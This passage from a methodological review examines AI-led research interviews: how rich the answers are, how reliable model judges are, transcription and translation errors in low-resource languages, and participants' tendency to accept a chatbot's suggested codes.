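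The researchers divided 39 of the conversations into 117 segments and coded them. The answers did well on the usual measures, with 87% of segments rated relevant and 82% clear. The researchers then added measures of richness, meaning how much an answer conveys about a person's own situation. Only 32% of segments explained why the person held a belief, which the researchers call cognitive empathy, and 22% contained a concrete example to support the person's reasons, which they call palpability.

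One employee wrote that AI should never cause emotional harm. When the chatbot asked for an example, the employee answered that AI should not call someone "fat" when they want help with their weight. The answer is clear, relevant and specific, but it contains nothing from the employee's own life and does not explain why emotional harm matters to them. This was partly because the chatbot often asked what AI systems should do in general instead of what had happened to the person.

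The study had no human interviewers, so it cannot show that a person would have got richer answers. The subject may also have made the answers less rich. A question about how important fairness is invites an opinion, whereas students in the Copenhagen interviews were first asked to recall a particular situation.

The fixed follow-up questions worked about as well as the model-written ones, which is a more troubling result for AI interviewers. Employees preferred the model-written questions, rating the experience 6.7 and 7.1 on an 11-point scale against 5.2 for the fixed version, and their conversations flowed more naturally. But the coders found no significant difference in relevance, specificity, clarity or either measure of richness. Any team considering an AI interviewer should probably try "Can you give an example?" first, since it costs nothing and cannot go off topic. GPT-3.5 is now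 very old, so a current model might well beat the fixed questions, but comparing it only with human interviewers would not show whether it does.

Other surveys report more favourable results on detail. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Sepulvado, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,800 people in which AI-assisted interviewing produced more detailed and informative answers but made the experience slightly worse for respondents. Respondents also confirmed the AI's codes.

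In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) examined which of these qualities matter for a study's findings, using 16,940 answers from 343 interviews in 14 research projects. They used GPT-5.4 to rate each answer on several qualities and on how closely it matched something in the project's published results. They then estimated how well each quality predicted that match, holding the others constant. Relevance to the study's research question had by far the largest standardised coefficient (0.54), followed by personal meaning (0.14), specificity (0.06) and length (0.05). Clarity had practically no effect.

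These numbers partly reflect the method. The same model rated both the qualities and the match with the results, so its quirks could make the two look more closely related than they are. Longer answers also have more room for detail and personal meaning, so the scores for those qualities include some of the benefit of length. Even so, these figures give little support to the claim that an interviewer is better because it collects more characters.

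*InterviewPlayground* includes a measure that combines relevance and length. A model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for relevance to the research question, multiplies that score by the answer's length, and adds up the results for the whole interview. An irrelevant answer adds nothing to the total, however long it is, but a rambling relevant answer still scores far higher than a brief, revealing one.

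### Models as judges of interviews

People cannot rate tens of thousands of answers by hand, so the value of such measures depends on whether a model's ratings match theirs. Simply counting how often two raters agree can mislead, because raters who put nearly everything in one category will agree most of the time by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

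An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders sort 100 answers into on-topic and off-topic and disagree about seven. If they use the two labels about equally often, chance would produce about 50 disagreements, and alpha is 1 − 7/50 = 0.86. If only 13 of their 200 labels are "off-topic", chance would produce about 12 disagreements, and alpha drops to 1 − 7/12 ≈ 0.42, even though the coders still agree on 93 answers.

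In Copenhagen, the two coders gave the same relevance score 93% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.37 because almost every score was a 5. They gave the same specificity score for just 53% of answers, but alpha was 0.65 because their scores varied more and were usually within a point of each other, which alpha treats as a smaller disagreement on ordered scales. The main comparison of quality depends on the specificity scores, and their alpha is just below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

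Cuevas and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, agreed with human coders. The highest kappa was 0.53, for whether the chatbot's follow-ups flowed naturally. For cognitive empathy, the highest was only 0.10. The team gave up on having a model rate the remaining conversations.

Ivey and colleagues got very different results in April 2026. They asked three people experienced in analysing interviews to rate 100 excerpts, and compared the median of their ratings with each model's rating. Averaged over eight measures, agreement with the median (alpha) was 0.74 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the three people's agreement with one another averaged 0.70. On the measure closest to cognitive empathy, GPT-5.4 reached 0.87.

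Better models probably explain much of this improvement, but the tests also differed. Ivey and colleagues balanced their excerpts so that each rating appeared about equally often, which raises the disagreement expected by chance and so tends to raise alpha. Using the median of three ratings also reduces the effect of individual mistakes. In an ordinary batch of interviews, where most answers are clear and on topic, the same judge's alpha could be noticeably lower. A team relying on a model judge should therefore check it on a random sample of its own transcripts as well as a balanced one.

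In *InterviewPlayground*, Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the interviewer, checking for leading or unclear questions and rating how well the interviewer adapted to the answers. Across five such measures, its agreement with human ratings (alpha) was between 0.60 and 0.80, about the same as or better than the agreement among the human raters. That is good enough to help a researcher decide which of several hundred transcripts to read first.

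### Speaking and typing

Whether people speak or type can affect their answers more than who is asking. Valli (2026), in *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews*, compared 252 AI-led interviews in which people spoke, typed or could choose. Spoken interviews contained 236% more words than typed ones and received 28% more thematic codes. At those rates, if a typed interview had 100 words and 10 codes, a spoken one would have 336 words and 12.8 codes. The additional codes may be worth the extra reading, but the gain is far smaller than the word count suggests.

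Wuttke and colleagues also found that spoken answers were longer than typed ones, though they had not planned the comparison. Their recording function worked so badly that only one of the five people interviewed by the AI relied mainly on it. Spoken answers averaged 63 words or word fragments, and typed answers averaged 21. Answers averaged 52 in the AI-led interviews overall and 33 in the human-led ones, so much of the AI's apparent lead in answer length came from speech. A student who watched one respondent type thought the effort of writing good sentences kept her from elaborating. But typing can also give people time to think, so shorter answers are sometimes more considered.

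The British research and innovation foundation Nesta and the Behavioural Insights Team hoped that chatbots would reach people whom ordinary research misses, such as busy teaching assistants. In one Nesta project on heat pumps, a chatbot interviewed 200 people over WhatsApp, who could reply when it suited them. Nesta researchers coded 120 of the transcripts by hand and analysed the other 80 with NotebookLM, an AI tool for working with documents. Because the two methods were used on different transcripts, their results can't be compared directly. To make that comparison, the researchers analysed 24 interviews from another project, each an hour long, both by hand and with NotebookLM.

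*Qui pose la question ?* (Guillaud, 2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* column by Sarah O'Connor, reports that people in early AI interviews gave short, superficial answers and that some consulted ChatGPT to find the "right" ones. ChatGPT's answers are usually clear, relevant and well organised, so they would do well on several of the standard measures while containing little or nothing about the participant. The Copenhagen team avoided this problem by having students come in person, which is difficult to arrange with hundreds of people on WhatsApp.

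In later trials, participants could send voice messages and use the language they were most comfortable in. Mallory Durran of Nesta says that people who were not speaking their first language in face-to-face interviews gave much richer information this way. This is one of the better reasons to use an AI interviewer, provided that the speech recognition works in those languages. But both the language and the interviewer changed, so a human interviewer who spoke the participant's language might have got equally rich or better answers. Where no such interviewer is available, as is common in fieldwork, the AI may still be the best option.

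### Disclosure to a machine

Nesta ran its trials partly in the hope of hearing about sensitive experiences, according to *Testing AI-powered interviewers with vulnerable groups*. Some later participants found the AI less judgemental and thought it was easier to share an experience without looking another person in the eye. Others, who were sceptical of AI, continued to give short answers.

There is evidence that people give more favourable answers when another person is present. Guillaud cites a British survey of working life that researchers ran both face to face and online in 2024. Only 14% of the people interviewed in person said they were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% online. Francis Green, one of the researchers, attributes such differences to people's wish to be well thought of, though the people who fill in online surveys may also differ from those interviewed in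 person. The survey didn't use an AI interviewer, so an ordinary web form may be enough to get franker answers. Because an AI interviewer responds almost like a person, it could even bring back some of the embarrassment of talking to one.

The interview experiments do not settle whether people are more open with an AI interviewer than with a human one. Valli's comparison of spoken and typed interviews used only AI interviewers. Participants reported similar willingness to open up in both formats, though 55% preferred typing for comfort and privacy, but feeling open is different from actually revealing something. Wuttke and colleagues had another student watch each AI-led interview, so their respondents were never alone with the machine. The skipped questions in Copenhagen could mean either that students trusted the AI less or that they felt freer to refuse it. If they felt freer, the same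 students might have given a human interviewer polite, evasive answers, which would be worse data than skipped questions.

A better test would randomly assign people to answer the same sensitive questions through a web form, an AI interviewer or a human interviewer. Ideally, the questions would cover facts that researchers could check against records, such as whether a student had failed an exam.

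In *InterviewPlayground*, people who were reluctant to discuss subjects such as discrimination often pressed a button to report the question or left a note in the survey afterwards, rather than telling the AI interviewer they were uncomfortable. Language models playing participants were more direct, with remarks such as "I don't really want to get into it", and the AI interviewer then moved on. Rehearsing with simulated participants can therefore make an interviewer look more considerate than it will be with real people, who may go quiet and then get another follow-up question.

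## Speech recognition and translation in interviews

A voice AI interviewer usually responds to a transcript of the participant's answer, without access to how the answer sounded. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design as three programs run in sequence. Speech recognition turns the participant's speech into text, a language model reads the text and writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. If the researchers do not speak the participant's language, a translation model also translates the transcript into their working language.

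Some newer models translate speech directly into English text. This removes a step where errors can enter, but it can leave the team without an original-language transcript to check against the recording. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping a separate transcript because people can inspect it. A team can ask the model for both a transcript and a translation, but the translation may not be based on the transcript.

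Live transcription is also less accurate. Tirumala and colleagues cite error rates of about 5% for the best English systems and about 10.9% on average when they work in real time. In a 200-word answer, that means about 10 wrong words compared with 22. Researchers can run the recording through a better recogniser later, but the AI interviewer will already have chosen its follow-up questions from the less accurate text. Errors affect open answers most, such as an account of a flood, because software has no list of possible answers to check them against. When someone has to choose from a list and the transcript reads "somewhat library", software can match it to "somewhat liberal".

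### Counting wrong words

To measure a recogniser's accuracy, researchers compare its output with a transcript that people have carefully checked. The word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript. With enough added words, the rate can exceed 100%.

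For example, an interviewee might give this 22-word answer: "Um, I mean, we did not, uh, hear the, the siren, you know, so we were, like, gonna stay in the house."

One recogniser produces the transcript "We did not hear the siren, so we were going to stay in the house." It leaves out eight words and changes "gonna" to "going to", which counts as one replacement and one addition, so its error rate is 10/22 ≈ 45%. A second recogniser only drops the word "not". Its error rate is 1/22 ≈ 4.5%, but its transcript makes the family appear to have heard the siren and ignored it. A planner who reads the first transcript will repair the siren, while one who reads the second may start a campaign to make people take it seriously.

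*WER is Unaware* (2025) describes medical transcripts in which the word error rate did not match the clinical impact of the errors. In one, a speaker ruled out a symptom by saying "not throat", but the recogniser wrote "not so". Clinicians rated the impact as significant, although the word error rate was only 11.8%. In another, "feeling" became "sitting", and the clinicians saw no impact even though the rate was 33.3%. Automatic measures of similarity in meaning did not solve the problem, as one gave the "throat" transcript 0.97 out of 1.

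*Beyond WER* (2026) therefore counts reversals separately, as the percentage of conversations in which a phrase such as "no fever" becomes "fever" or the other way round. An interview team could do much the same by checking every "not", "never" and "nobody" in a sample of recordings against the transcripts.

### Errors that look right

A speech recogniser predicts the most probable sequence of words for the sounds in a recording, so its mistakes are often plausible. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) ran a version of Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser, on five-minute recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. The men spoke in a quiet room with microphones around their necks, but errors still made up about 10% of the transcripts. Of the 1,341 errors, 59% were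 substitutions, and 88.5% of those lost the original meaning.

Some substitutions made sense in context and sounded like the recording, but meant something else. "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that", and a remark about Urdu lessons in Bradford became "You can do it in Brazil". Errors like these made up 26.5% of all substitutions, or about 210 in 65 minutes of speech (roughly three a minute). Many would not affect a study's findings, because the count includes small shifts of meaning, such as a change of tense.

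People who check transcripts miss many of these errors. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues describe, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected the wrong place names and pronouns. The three linguists also overlooked several errors in their first rounds of checking, despite their training in phonetics. They suggest priming as a cause, because reading a phrase makes a listener more likely to hear it. Checkers should therefore probably listen to each passage before reading the transcript, although this takes longer.

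Search-and-replace would not repair the place names in the transcript, because the recogniser got them wrong in different ways. It got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and otherwise wrote things like "Brazil", "Baffin" or "profile". It also supplied words for 57 of the 69 stretches of speech that the linguists could not make out, and left out the other 12 without marking the gap. A careful human transcriber would have written "inaudible" in all 69 places.

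### Text that nobody spoke

Recognisers can also write phrases that match nothing in the recording. This became widely known in 2024, when Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, an archive for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example by adding violence. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) adds that inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses. People in interviews often pause before answering a difficult question.

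The later Whisper large-v3 has the same problem. In a test cited by the same 2026 paper, it produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes a modification that cuts such invented text by more than 80% without harming ordinary recognition. In tests for *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer systems from other companies wrote text for 25% to 29% of noise-only files, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own model.

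In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators listen to 3,611 clips of company earnings calls and mark every phrase that any of seven speech recognisers had made up. On average, 30.9% of a recogniser's transcripts contained at least one. The figure would be much lower for ordinary recordings, because the team picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed. Made-up phrases also appeared in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, so a low error rate does not rule them out.

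Ten stock phrases per recogniser, including "thank you", "okay", "yeah" and "yes", accounted for an average of 55% of the inventions. An invented "yes" does little damage in an earnings call, but in an interview it may follow "Did the warning reach you?" and be taken as the participant's answer. Deleting every "yes" would also remove the real ones. The best automatic detector that Barański and colleagues tried on Whisper large-v3 flagged 58.5% of the transcripts with inventions, and about 46% of its flags were false alarms.

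### Noise, short answers and less-resourced languages

Tay and colleagues tested seven speech recognisers, including GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Their average error rate was 4.1% for clean recordings of people reading English aloud and 19.9% for English conversation. Adding short bursts of noise between stretches of speech raised the error rate for conversation to 87.6%. Error rates for English with non-native accents were much lower, between 2.2% and 6.8%.

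On English utterances of fewer than six words, the seven speech recognisers had error rates from 38.7% to 73.9%. People made errors in only 4.7% of cases, so the recordings were clear enough to understand. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest error rate, although it was the best of the seven at mixed-language speech, so a team cannot infer from one kind of recording how a recogniser will do on another. Interviews are full of short answers like "not really" and "only once", which give a reader little context for spotting a transcription error.

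The gap is wider in languages with little transcribed speech for training. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 openly available recognisers on 39 African languages. The best had a median word error rate of 32%, and the twelfth-best on its list had a rate of 96%. *Nufo* (Keli, Sanogo and colleagues, 2026) assembled 174 hours of speech in Ewe, a West African language with millions of speakers. Its best model still had an error rate of 38% after further training on these recordings.

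Word error rates can make a transcript look worse than it is, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. Muchai and colleagues' best models got only 9% to 10% of characters wrong. But one wrong letter can sometimes reverse the meaning. In Swahili, *atakuja* means "she will come" and *hatakuja* means "she will not come".

Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriVox-v2*, used unscripted speech, which is closer to an interview. These are some of their word error rates:

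| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Sahara-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Kinyarwanda | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Hausa | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Yoruba | 29.6% | 27.1% |
| Igbo | 42.5% | 28.7% |
| Fulani | 72.9% | 35.2% |

Sahara-v2 comes from the company where Awobade and colleagues work, and the test had only 46 sentences in Fulani. Still, the differences between languages are large enough to affect how a project transcribes interviews. A project in Swahili could correct an automatic transcript, but with Fulani it would probably be quicker to have a person transcribe from scratch.

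### Claude and the national languages of Mali

Translation has a similar shortage of data. *The Serendipity of Claude AI* (Dembele, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) tested Claude's translations from French into each of Mali's 13 national languages. It compared Claude's versions of a story called "Niamoye" and passages from the national mining code with existing human translations.

The team used two automatic scores, both out of 100. BLEU counts short runs of words a translation shares with the human version, and chrF counts shared runs of characters. Experts from the two government bodies responsible for the languages, the Academy of Languages and a directorate for non-formal education, then rated the translations of the story. The table gives the story's scores and the experts' accuracy ratings, in order of BLEU.

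| Language | BLEU | chrF | Academy | Directorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bambara | 43.1 | 64.8 | Good | Excellent |
| Kassonke | 5.1 | 29.7 | Poor | Very poor |
| Soninke | 3.2 | 32.3 | Excellent | Good |
| Fula | 2.0 | 25.2 | Very good | Very good |
| Tamasheq | 2.0 | 22.7 | Unusable | Unusable |
| Songhay | 1.9 | 21.2 | Fair | Good |
| Dogon | 1.9 | 17.4 | Fair | Unusable |
| Maninka | 1.6 | 15.7 | No rating | No rating |
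| Bozo | 1.5 | 14.8 | Very poor | Fair |
| Senara | 1.3 | 21.8 | Unusable | Poor |
| Minyanka | 1.3 | 11.9 | Very poor | Fair |
| Bomu | 0.8 | 13.6 | Fair | Unusable |
| Hassaniya | No reference | No reference | Fair | Unusable |

Dembele and colleagues count four languages as good: Bambara, Soninke, Fula and Songhay. Only Bambara stands out clearly in the automatic scores. Kassonke has the second-highest BLEU score, but both sets of experts rated it poor or worse. Fula and Tamasheq have nearly the same scores, yet experts found Fula very good and Tamasheq unusable. The team concludes that automatic scores "may fail catastrophically" for languages with very few resources.

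Their explanation is that Claude could imitate the look of Kassonke from very little text without producing anything intelligible, while in Fula it conveyed the ideas but used different words from the human translator. That is plausible, and the same could happen wherever the only reference is a single human translation. Even more strangely, the mining code gave Fula and four other languages a score of exactly zero. Two texts in the same alphabet almost always share some letters, so those zeros probably come from missing text or a different script. The experts also disagreed sharply about Dogon and Bomu.

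This tests only the direction an AI interviewer needs for its questions, from French into Fula. Answers have to be translated the other way. Earlier research cited by Dembele and colleagues found Claude significantly better at translating into English than out of it, so answers may be translated more accurately than these results suggest. They may also be harder to check, because a model that has misunderstood Kassonke can still write fluent English, whereas a Kassonke speaker can see at once that a Kassonke translation is nonsense.

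Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, tested 15 models on 22 language pairs. They measured the share of each model's fixed vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words) that was used in sample text from a language. For Arabic, one Qwen model used 2,469 of its 151,669 tokens, or 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low shares in nearly all the models, and translation quality dropped in the pairs that included them. Across language pairs, the correlation between this share and translation quality was between 0.32 and 0.72, depending on the model.

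Translations also tended to be worse between languages with very different grammar, and pairs without English did worse than pairs with it, so a team that works in French or Spanish may get poorer translations than one that works in English. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, wrote more of them for poorly covered languages, but this helped only some models. These findings are all correlations, and languages with few tokens usually have little training text too, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Qian and Scherrer also measured quality with automatic scores, which may be least reliable for the languages whose results they wanted to explain.

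### Four interviews through Skype Translator

*Machine Translation-Mediated Interviewing as a Method for Gathering Data in Qualitative Research* describes an early pilot from the summer of 2015, in which Mary Nurminen interviewed four Spanish-speaking men in Central and South America about a program for translating PDF files. She typed in English from Finland, they typed in Spanish, and Skype Translator showed each side both the original and the translation. She planned 30 minutes for each interview, but the interviews took between 42 and 73 minutes, partly because both sides had to keep clarifying what they meant.

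One participant used *hojas* to mean pages, and the program translated it as "leaves". Nurminen guessed what he meant and used "pages" in her reply, which the program translated as *páginas*. Ten minutes later he wrote *hojas* again, then corrected himself, and 20 minutes after that he used *página* from the start. In other cases Nurminen rephrased an unclear message and asked whether she had understood it, or replaced a verb she had used after a participant asked what she meant.

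They noticed these problems because both texts were on the screen and nearly everyone could read a little of the other language. Nurminen knew basic Spanish, and three of the four men knew some English. Some points were still unclear after the interviews. The participants had no such doubts, and one said she had understood him "at 100%". But they could not know how their words had been interpreted, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the translation worked.

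The tool is obsolete, but a current voice interviewer can easily make errors even harder to notice. A farmer who speaks into a phone hears only the next question in her own language. If it seems odd, she may just think the interviewer is strange. In *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, a survey of research, Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025) report that people do confuse translation errors with errors by the other person, and that they adapt to the machine by repeating themselves and using a narrower range of words. Switching from *hojas* to *páginas* did no harm in an interview about software, but when researchers want to know how people describe their own lives, they lose some of that information if people avoid words they would normally use.

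### Respect, idiom and mixed speech

Translation loses some meaning even when every sentence is roughly right. A Hindi speaker who mentions an official can use an ordinary verb form or a respectful plural, but English has "he came" for both. If a villager speaks respectfully of every official except one, the English transcript will not show it. When translating from English into Hindi, the model has to choose a form of address, and one that suits a teenager may insult an older person.

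An idiom can be mistranslated by taking it literally or by taking it figuratively. In Spanish, *estamos con el agua al cuello* literally means "we are up to our necks in water", and people say it when they are in serious trouble, often with money. In a flood interview it could mean either. A literal translation lets the reader consider both meanings, whereas "we are in serious trouble" gives no sign that the speaker may have been describing the water.

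Code-mixing causes trouble earlier, during recognition, because many recognisers assume that each utterance is in a single language. Tay and colleagues explain that such systems may write foreign words as similar-sounding words in the main language or drop them. The mixed Sinhala and English spoken in the Nilwala basin would be hard for them to transcribe. A switch between languages can also be informative. A woman might use only her own language until she says "depression" in English, perhaps because she first heard the word at a clinic. Once the transcript is translated into English, readers cannot see the switch unless someone has marked it.

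Most transcripts also omit pauses and tone. *Automating Language, Losing Relationality*, an essay on the blog of the anthropology group CASTAC, gives the example of a grandmother who pauses before answering a child. Part of her meaning lies in the silence, her tone and their shared history, none of which is available to a model that receives only text.

### Back-translation

Researchers who cannot read a language often check a translation by having a person or another program translate it back, then comparing the result with the original. This catches many major errors, but it misses mistakes that are undone when the text is translated back, and it can make a correct translation look wrong.

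| Original | Translation | Back-translation | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *hojas* (pages) | leaves | *hojas* | Texts match, error missed |
| *atakuja*, about a woman | he will come | *atakuja* | Texts match, error missed |
| *no sonó la alarma* (the alarm did not sound) | the alarm sounded | *sonó la alarma* | Texts differ, error found |
| *no sonó la alarma* | the alarm did not go off | *la alarma no se activó* | Texts differ, but the translation was right |

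The Swahili verb in the second row does not specify whether the person is a man or a woman, so the wrong "he" disappears when the English is translated back into Swahili. Back-translation probably misses more errors like this when the same model translates in both directions, since a model that has learned a wrong meaning for a word can apply it both times.

A back-translation that closely matches the original can also make people overconfident. Carpuat and colleagues describe an experiment by Zouhar and others in which people had to produce text in a language they did not know. Seeing a back-translation made them more confident in the text but did not improve it.

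Back-translation also starts from the transcript. If the recogniser heard *atakuja* when the woman said *hatakuja*, even a perfect translation and back-translation will preserve the error. Oluka and Mashau, in *Preserving Participant Meaning in AI-Mediated Multilingual Qualitative Research*, call for a "chain of custody" in which researchers keep every version of the text, log each change and trace each claim back to its source. Such records matter most when researchers code only the English, as with translated interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. A bilingual person can then listen to the few passages on which a finding depends, even if the project cannot afford to have every interview checked.

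### Human interpreters

Human interpreters make mistakes too, as Feinberg and colleagues' comparison in medicine showed, and their presence affects what people are willing to say. *Mediated research encounters* (2018) draws on interviews through interpreters in three post-conflict settings in South Asia and treats the interpreter's position as a question of research method. A widow may tell a female interpreter from another town about a theft that she would never mention in front of a neighbour's son. An interpreter may also soften a question about violence because asking it bluntly would be rude, or shorten a complaint she has heard many times that week.

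Some participants may speak more freely through a translation program than through an interpreter who has relatives in the village, while others may worry more about where the recording goes. Both interpreters and software can soften or shorten an answer, but researchers cannot rely on software to explain why it did so. A good interpreter can also interrupt to ask whether someone means pages or leaves, and can tell the researcher afterwards that a participant lowered her voice when a particular man walked past.

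With either, the recording should include the questions as the participant heard them, so that a second speaker of the language can check whether a short answer followed a question softened in translation.

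## Participants as the check on the AI's record: two studies

A second speaker of Sinhala can compare a translation with the recording, but only the person who spoke can say what she meant. In a participant check, or member checking, the people who gave the data say whether the record or the finding is right. An AI interviewer can run this check during the conversation at almost no cost. Researchers tried this in a survey experiment with 1,800 Americans. The study by Gheyi and colleagues had no step in which participants judged whether the AI interviewer's summary was right.

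### "Is that correct?"

Sepulvado and six colleagues at NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran their survey as a text chat over three days in July 2024. They recruited people from a commercial online panel and asked about the country's most important problem, the state of the economy and the reasons for it, their main source of news and, if they had a job, their occupation. They randomly divided people into three groups, each with 601 completed interviews. One group got no follow-up questions, another got follow-ups that asked for more detail or a clearer answer, and only the third checked the chatbot's codes.

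The chatbot had a list of categories for each question but no example answers for them. When it detected a category in an answer, it told the person "I interpreted your answer as generally being about" that category, such as immigration, and asked "Is that correct?" Anyone who clicked "No", or whose answer the chatbot could not categorize, picked from the full list. For the question about the most important problem, the list had 20 issues and "None of the above". If an answer touched on several categories, the chatbot asked about only one of them.

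Three human coders later coded a sample of 100 answers to each question. The table compares their judgments with the respondents'. Accuracy is the share of all answers for which the chatbot's choice, including a choice to assign no code, matched the judgment of the respondent or the coders. The last two columns cover only the codes the chatbot assigned.

| Question | Accuracy according to respondents | Accuracy according to coders | Codes respondents confirmed | Codes coders upheld |
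|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 74% | 73% | 96% | 80% |
| Economy, good or bad | 96% | 91% | 96% | 91% |
| Economy, reasons | 81% | 72% | 96% | 67% |
| Main news source | 66% | 71% | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 85% | 83% | 92% | 78% |

Take the news sources. Out of 100 codes, respondents confirmed 93 and coders upheld 61. If the coders were right, 39 codes were wrong, and even if all seven rejected codes were among them, respondents let 32 wrong codes through. The share of correct codes among the confirmed ones was then at best

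0.61 / 0.93 ≈ 0.66,

compared with 0.61 before anyone checked. Averaged over the five questions, the check raised the share of correct codes from about 75% to at most 80%. These are rough figures, because the coders saw only a sample of the answers, but a "yes" from a respondent was clearly worth very little.

The check did better at filling gaps. The chatbot detected only 61% of the news sources that respondents confirmed, and they picked the rest from the list. Some of those choices may have been wrong too. Respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders applied it to between 10% and 40% of answers, depending on the question. This probably explains why the chatbot's accuracy on news sources looks worse when measured against respondents' choices. When the chatbot rightly assigned no code and the respondent picked one anyway, this counted against the chatbot.

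The coders can be wrong. Someone who types "everything costs a fortune and nobody is hiring" may agree that the answer is about jobs because jobs worry her most, while a coder who sees only the text chooses the cost of living. So part of the gap may arise because respondents know better than the coders what they meant. The NORC team attributes the gap to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is proposed, but the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. To do that, the chatbot would have had to propose some codes that were known to be wrong.

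### Why people say yes

A smaller experiment came close to doing this. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, analysed 67 face-to-face interviews in which people tried out draft survey questions and explained how they had understood them. One question was about whether people should be judged by their own actions rather than their family's. The interviewers asked 26 people an open question about whom they had pictured doing the judging. They asked the other 41 to say yes or no to a deliberately unlikely reading, that they had thought primarily of strangers.

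Across all the draft questions, people said yes to 45.2% of the unlikely readings. People who got the open version gave the same readings 22.8% of the time, usually alongside another one. The difference is larger when counting only people whose only reading was the unlikely one, at 38.6% compared with 9.6% for the open version.

The yes-or-no questions also produced fewer corrections. People offered a different reading 74.1% of the time when asked openly, but only 13.3% of the time when asked to say yes or no. Another 41.6% of the yes-or-no answers were a plain "no", from which the researchers learned that they were wrong but not what the right reading was.

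Conrad and colleagues give two common explanations for acquiescence. Agreeing feels polite, and it saves people the effort of thinking a question through without making them look careless. In the yes-or-no group, people without a bachelor's degree accepted 53% of the unlikely readings, compared with 31% for those with one, while education made little difference when the question was open. This fits the effort explanation if such questions are harder for people with less schooling. The team had also expected Latino and older respondents to agree more often but found no such pattern. With 41 people in the group, it could easily have missed a difference.

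NORC's respondents had no human interviewer to be polite to, yet they still accepted most of the wrong codes. The design of the chat may explain why, because disagreeing took more effort than agreeing. Clicking "Yes" finished the question, whereas clicking "No" brought up a long list, which about two thirds of respondents would have had to read on a phone.

The NORC team suggests replacing the yes-or-no question with a list in which the chatbot's code appears as the default or suggested answer. That would make disagreeing quicker, but people would still be shown a proposed answer, and accepting it would still take the least work. The team also suggests offering several candidate codes and letting people select all that apply. This seems better, provided no option is already ticked. "None of these" would still need to be easy to find, given how rarely people chose it.

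The false codes matter more for some uses than for others. The frequencies of the categories that people confirmed correlated at 0.75 to 0.88 with those in the other groups, and people who rejected a code often chose a related one, such as inflation instead of jobs. The codes may therefore be good enough for ranking the nation's worries, but they are not good enough for a researcher who wants to find everyone who named a particular news source and read what they said.

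In their April 2025 preprint, Sepulvado and colleagues concluded that the chatbots' performance was too varied to support rigorous statistical conclusions. The published article reports the same coding results but refers to "a high degree of accuracy". The preprint's description fits the results for news sources, while the article's fits those for the question about whether the economy was good or bad. The chatbot used a model from the GPT-3 family that was already old in 2024. A current model would presumably propose fewer wrong codes, but there is no reason to expect people to become better at rejecting the ones that remain.

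### Longer answers and more dropouts

The group that was asked for more detail wrote better answers in two respects. Coders who did not know which group an answer came from compared this group's full answers with those of people who got no follow-ups. For the two opinion questions together, the share of specific answers was about 50 percentage points higher in the group asked for more detail, and the share that gave reasons was about 35 points higher. Relevance and completeness hardly differed, but nearly all the answers to these questions were relevant even without follow-ups.

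The chatbot was only partly responsible for the extra text. The researchers write that it could generally identify when people needed to elaborate, but for each question it followed up on at least 96% of the answers. A program that always asked "Could you tell me more?" would have followed up on almost the same answers. In the study by Cuevas and colleagues, such fixed follow-ups worked about as well as model-written ones. The extra text also used much the same vocabulary as other participants' answers, so it may have contained few ideas that were new to the survey as a whole.

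The online appendix by Sepulvado and colleagues shows what the follow-ups cost. Times are averages for people who finished.

| Group | Finished | Dropped out | Dropout rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-ups | 601 | 43 | 6.7% | 3.3 minutes |
| Confirming codes | 601 | 64 | 9.6% | 4.4 minutes |
| Requests for detail | 601 | 88 | 12.8% | 6.4 minutes |

The text of the article attributes the 88 dropouts to the group that confirmed codes, but its question-by-question results match the appendix. The difference between 43 and 64 could still be due to chance. Confirming codes had no measurable effect on how people rated the survey, and requests for detail made the survey slightly harder and more frustrating, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. People annoyed enough to leave never rated the survey, so the true burden is probably somewhat higher.

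A participant check can take about a minute and annoy hardly anyone. But a report could then mislead readers by describing its codes as "confirmed by respondents", which sounds much stronger than a rise from 75% to 80%.

### Sixty-six summaries without their conversations

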